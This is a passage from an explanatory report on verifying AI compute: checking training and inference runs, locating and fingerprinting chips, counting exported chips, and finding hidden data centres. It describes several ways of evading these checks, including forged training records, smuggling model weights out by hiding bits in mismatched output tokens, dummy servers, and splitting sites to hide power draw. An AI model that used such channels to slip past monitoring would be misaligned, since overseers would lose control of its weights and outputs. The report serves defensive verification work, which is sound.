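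The system rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. Its F1 score, which combines missed cheating and false accusations into one number with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The statistics failed to expose forgers who copied them from genuine runs, and only repeating the work caught these forgers. Repeating five randomly chosen segments gives a 97% chance of finding a fake if half the segments are faked, but only a 5% chance if 1% are.

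Checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the verifier carried out a complete training run for comparison. No inspectorate would have the resources to do that for a leading model. Repeating the chosen segments took less than 1.5 seconds and accounted for most of the accuracy, so a check without the full run might work almost as well, though the verifier would need another way to decide how much difference to tolerate. Later researchers defeated an earlier method of this kind, proof-of-learning, by producing false training records that passed its checks with less computation than honest training.

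The tolerance matters because the small differences between honest calculations can accumulate over a training run, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains. They also affect inference. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers.

Karvonen and colleagues greatly reduced this variation by having the company and the verifier use the same random numbers. The verifier's model then chose the same token (a word or piece of a word) as the company's more than 98% of the time. Within 300 tokens, the researchers could tell almost perfectly whether a company had secretly switched to a compressed version of the model with less precise weights. Smaller changes were harder to detect when honest companies used different types of chip, because the verifier had to tolerate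 more variation.

Some developers already use checks like these. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on computers around the world that the organisers did not have to trust. Each computer sent a compact record of its internal calculations, and a trusted machine repeated the calculations to check the record. *INTELLECT-2* calls this method, TOPLOC, reliable at detecting compressed models, but Karvonen and colleagues report that it misses such small deviations. The disagreement shows that detection depends heavily on where the verifier sets the threshold.

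The tokens that fail to match are also a security risk. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers thieves who smuggle a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in its ordinary answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each mismatched token could carry about 17 bits, the number needed to give every token in the vocabulary its own number. If 2% of tokens fail to match even when no one is stealing weights, a thief could hide up to 34 bits in every 100 tokens without increasing the number of mismatches.

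### Testing where a chip is

Signal timing can show that a chip is no farther away than its operator claims. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 km. A reply after 20 milliseconds only shows that the chip is within 3,000 km. *GeoFINDR* (2025), which applies the idea to rented cloud computers, points out that the delay includes time spent inside the cloud company's network. An honest operator with a slow connection may therefore be unable to prove exactly where its chips are.

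The registered positions of the servers that send the signals can also be wrong. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test in which 169 measuring stations responded. One was registered far away but replied within a millisecond, which is physically impossible over that distance. The other readings contradicted it, so the researchers could discard it. This would be harder for inspectors if a state had deliberately given false positions for many stations.

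Timing can't verify a chip's location if a different device answers with a stolen key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) therefore identified chips by tiny manufacturing differences. They ran a short program on 24 H200s, 480 times in all, and identified the right chip from a single run 98.8% of the time. When they ran the program twice and kept the better match, they identified the right chip every time.

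The experiment is good evidence that a fingerprint can identify a chip, but 24 chips are too few to show whether fingerprints would remain distinct among millions. Tee and Happel have also not yet established whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages or its temperature changes. The experiment did not test whether the same program could locate a chip, and the program's speed would be a problem for that use. It took about 2.9 seconds, and if that varied by 1%, the extra 29 milliseconds would be enough for a signal to travel about 4,300 km and back.

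### Counting chips from the outside

Counting chips does not require understanding what they compute, but even the US government has incomplete records of where exported chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US controls on exports with civilian and military uses, receives the quantities and buyers listed in export filings. These figures are cumulative shipment totals and do not show how many chips are at a site today. In accounting terms, BIS has a record of receipts but often lacks a record of later transfers and a physical inventory. Some approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules do not require such logs.

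Chips are hardest to track after the first sale. A few large distributors sell Nvidia's chips to many small resellers around the world, and Nvidia is not liable for what happens next unless it knows that a reseller intends to divert them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate the effectiveness of document checks as low. They rate inspections highly, but describe a case in which inspectors apparently faced an elaborate deception.

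In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a US server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly put non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. IAEA inspectors guard against dummies by measuring radiation, but inspectors at a data centre would have to switch the server on, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

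Small percentage errors in a count can matter a great deal. Under the assumptions used for the imaginary site, 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, enough for one very large training run. If the world had 10 million such chips and a count missed 1% of them, the uncounted chips could complete 12 training runs a year, each using 10^26 FLOP.

### Using chips in another country

Even a perfect count of the chips in China would have missed some of the computation available to Chinese developers, because they could rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres and use them over the internet. A register would correctly list these chips as being in Malaysia, for example, but would not show who was using them.

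BIS moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Certain transactions with American-owned companies are exempt from this requirement, but exporters must report them.

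According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop companies using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. The agency's announcement did not include an estimate of how much computation Chinese developers had obtained this way.

The rule depends on data-centre operators knowing who their customers are. Checking company ownership before a sale can uncover some intermediaries, but Avellar and Grunewald note that such checks cannot detect what happens after the sale. They also suggest auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. This would start to connect the ledger of chips to the ledger of computation, but nobody yet uses such an audit to enforce export controls.

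### Looking for undeclared data centres

None of the experiments on known chips would help if a state had built a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden sites as a separate task and suggest relying on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff, with satellite images and public information as less reliable supplements. Inspectors eventually found Iraq's calutrons in a similar way.

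Ansari lists infrared imaging and power monitoring as ways to find undeclared sites, but gives no figures for how many sites they would find or how often they would misidentify another building as an AI data centre. The facility-level detector's false-alarm rate can't be used instead, because inspectors can only put a meter on a building they already know about.

A site is less visible if its owners are willing to train more slowly. A year-long training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 8,000 of the imaginary site's chips. If each used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site would need 12 megawatts. Finishing in a month would take about 12 times as many chips and 12 times as much power. Iraq faced a similar choice between a fast route that risked discovery and a slow one that was easier to hide.

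Owners could also divide the chips among several buildings. With ten, each would need only 1.2 megawatts, and its heat would be less conspicuous. Slow connections between buildings would make many kinds of training less efficient, but *INTELLECT-2* shows that at least some training can use computers spread around the world. Older models needed even less power. According to Ansari, BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than many large shops and offices use.

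### Where the nuclear evidence is stronger

The IAEA bases its estimates of measurement error on decades of operating experience and, at many plants, on years of paired measurements by operators and inspectors. For compute, researchers have measured on a few chips how often a classifier mistakes one kind of work for another. They have also measured the energy per operation on four A100s, and the results agreed to within 2% or 3%. For a whole data centre, they have had to rely on simulations and assumptions, including assumptions about how well energy measurements from an inspector's chip apply to an operator's.

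The error in a site's total depends on whether the errors on different chips are independent. If each of 100,000 chips had an independent random error of 5%, the error in their total would be less than 0.02%. But if inspectors misjudged the efficiency of every chip by the same 5%, the total would also be wrong by 5%. Such systematic error, rather than random error, limits accountancy at large plutonium plants, and no one has measured it for a large AI site.

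Nuclear inspectors have also dealt with governments that lied to them, in Iraq, North Korea and Iran. In the compute experiments, the same researchers usually designed both the disguises and the detectors. Kimpson's study of the H200 did not include an operator who adapted to the monitor, and the alleged deception in the Super Micro case was by smugglers, who had far fewer resources than a state. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but they would depend on people being willing to expose their own government.
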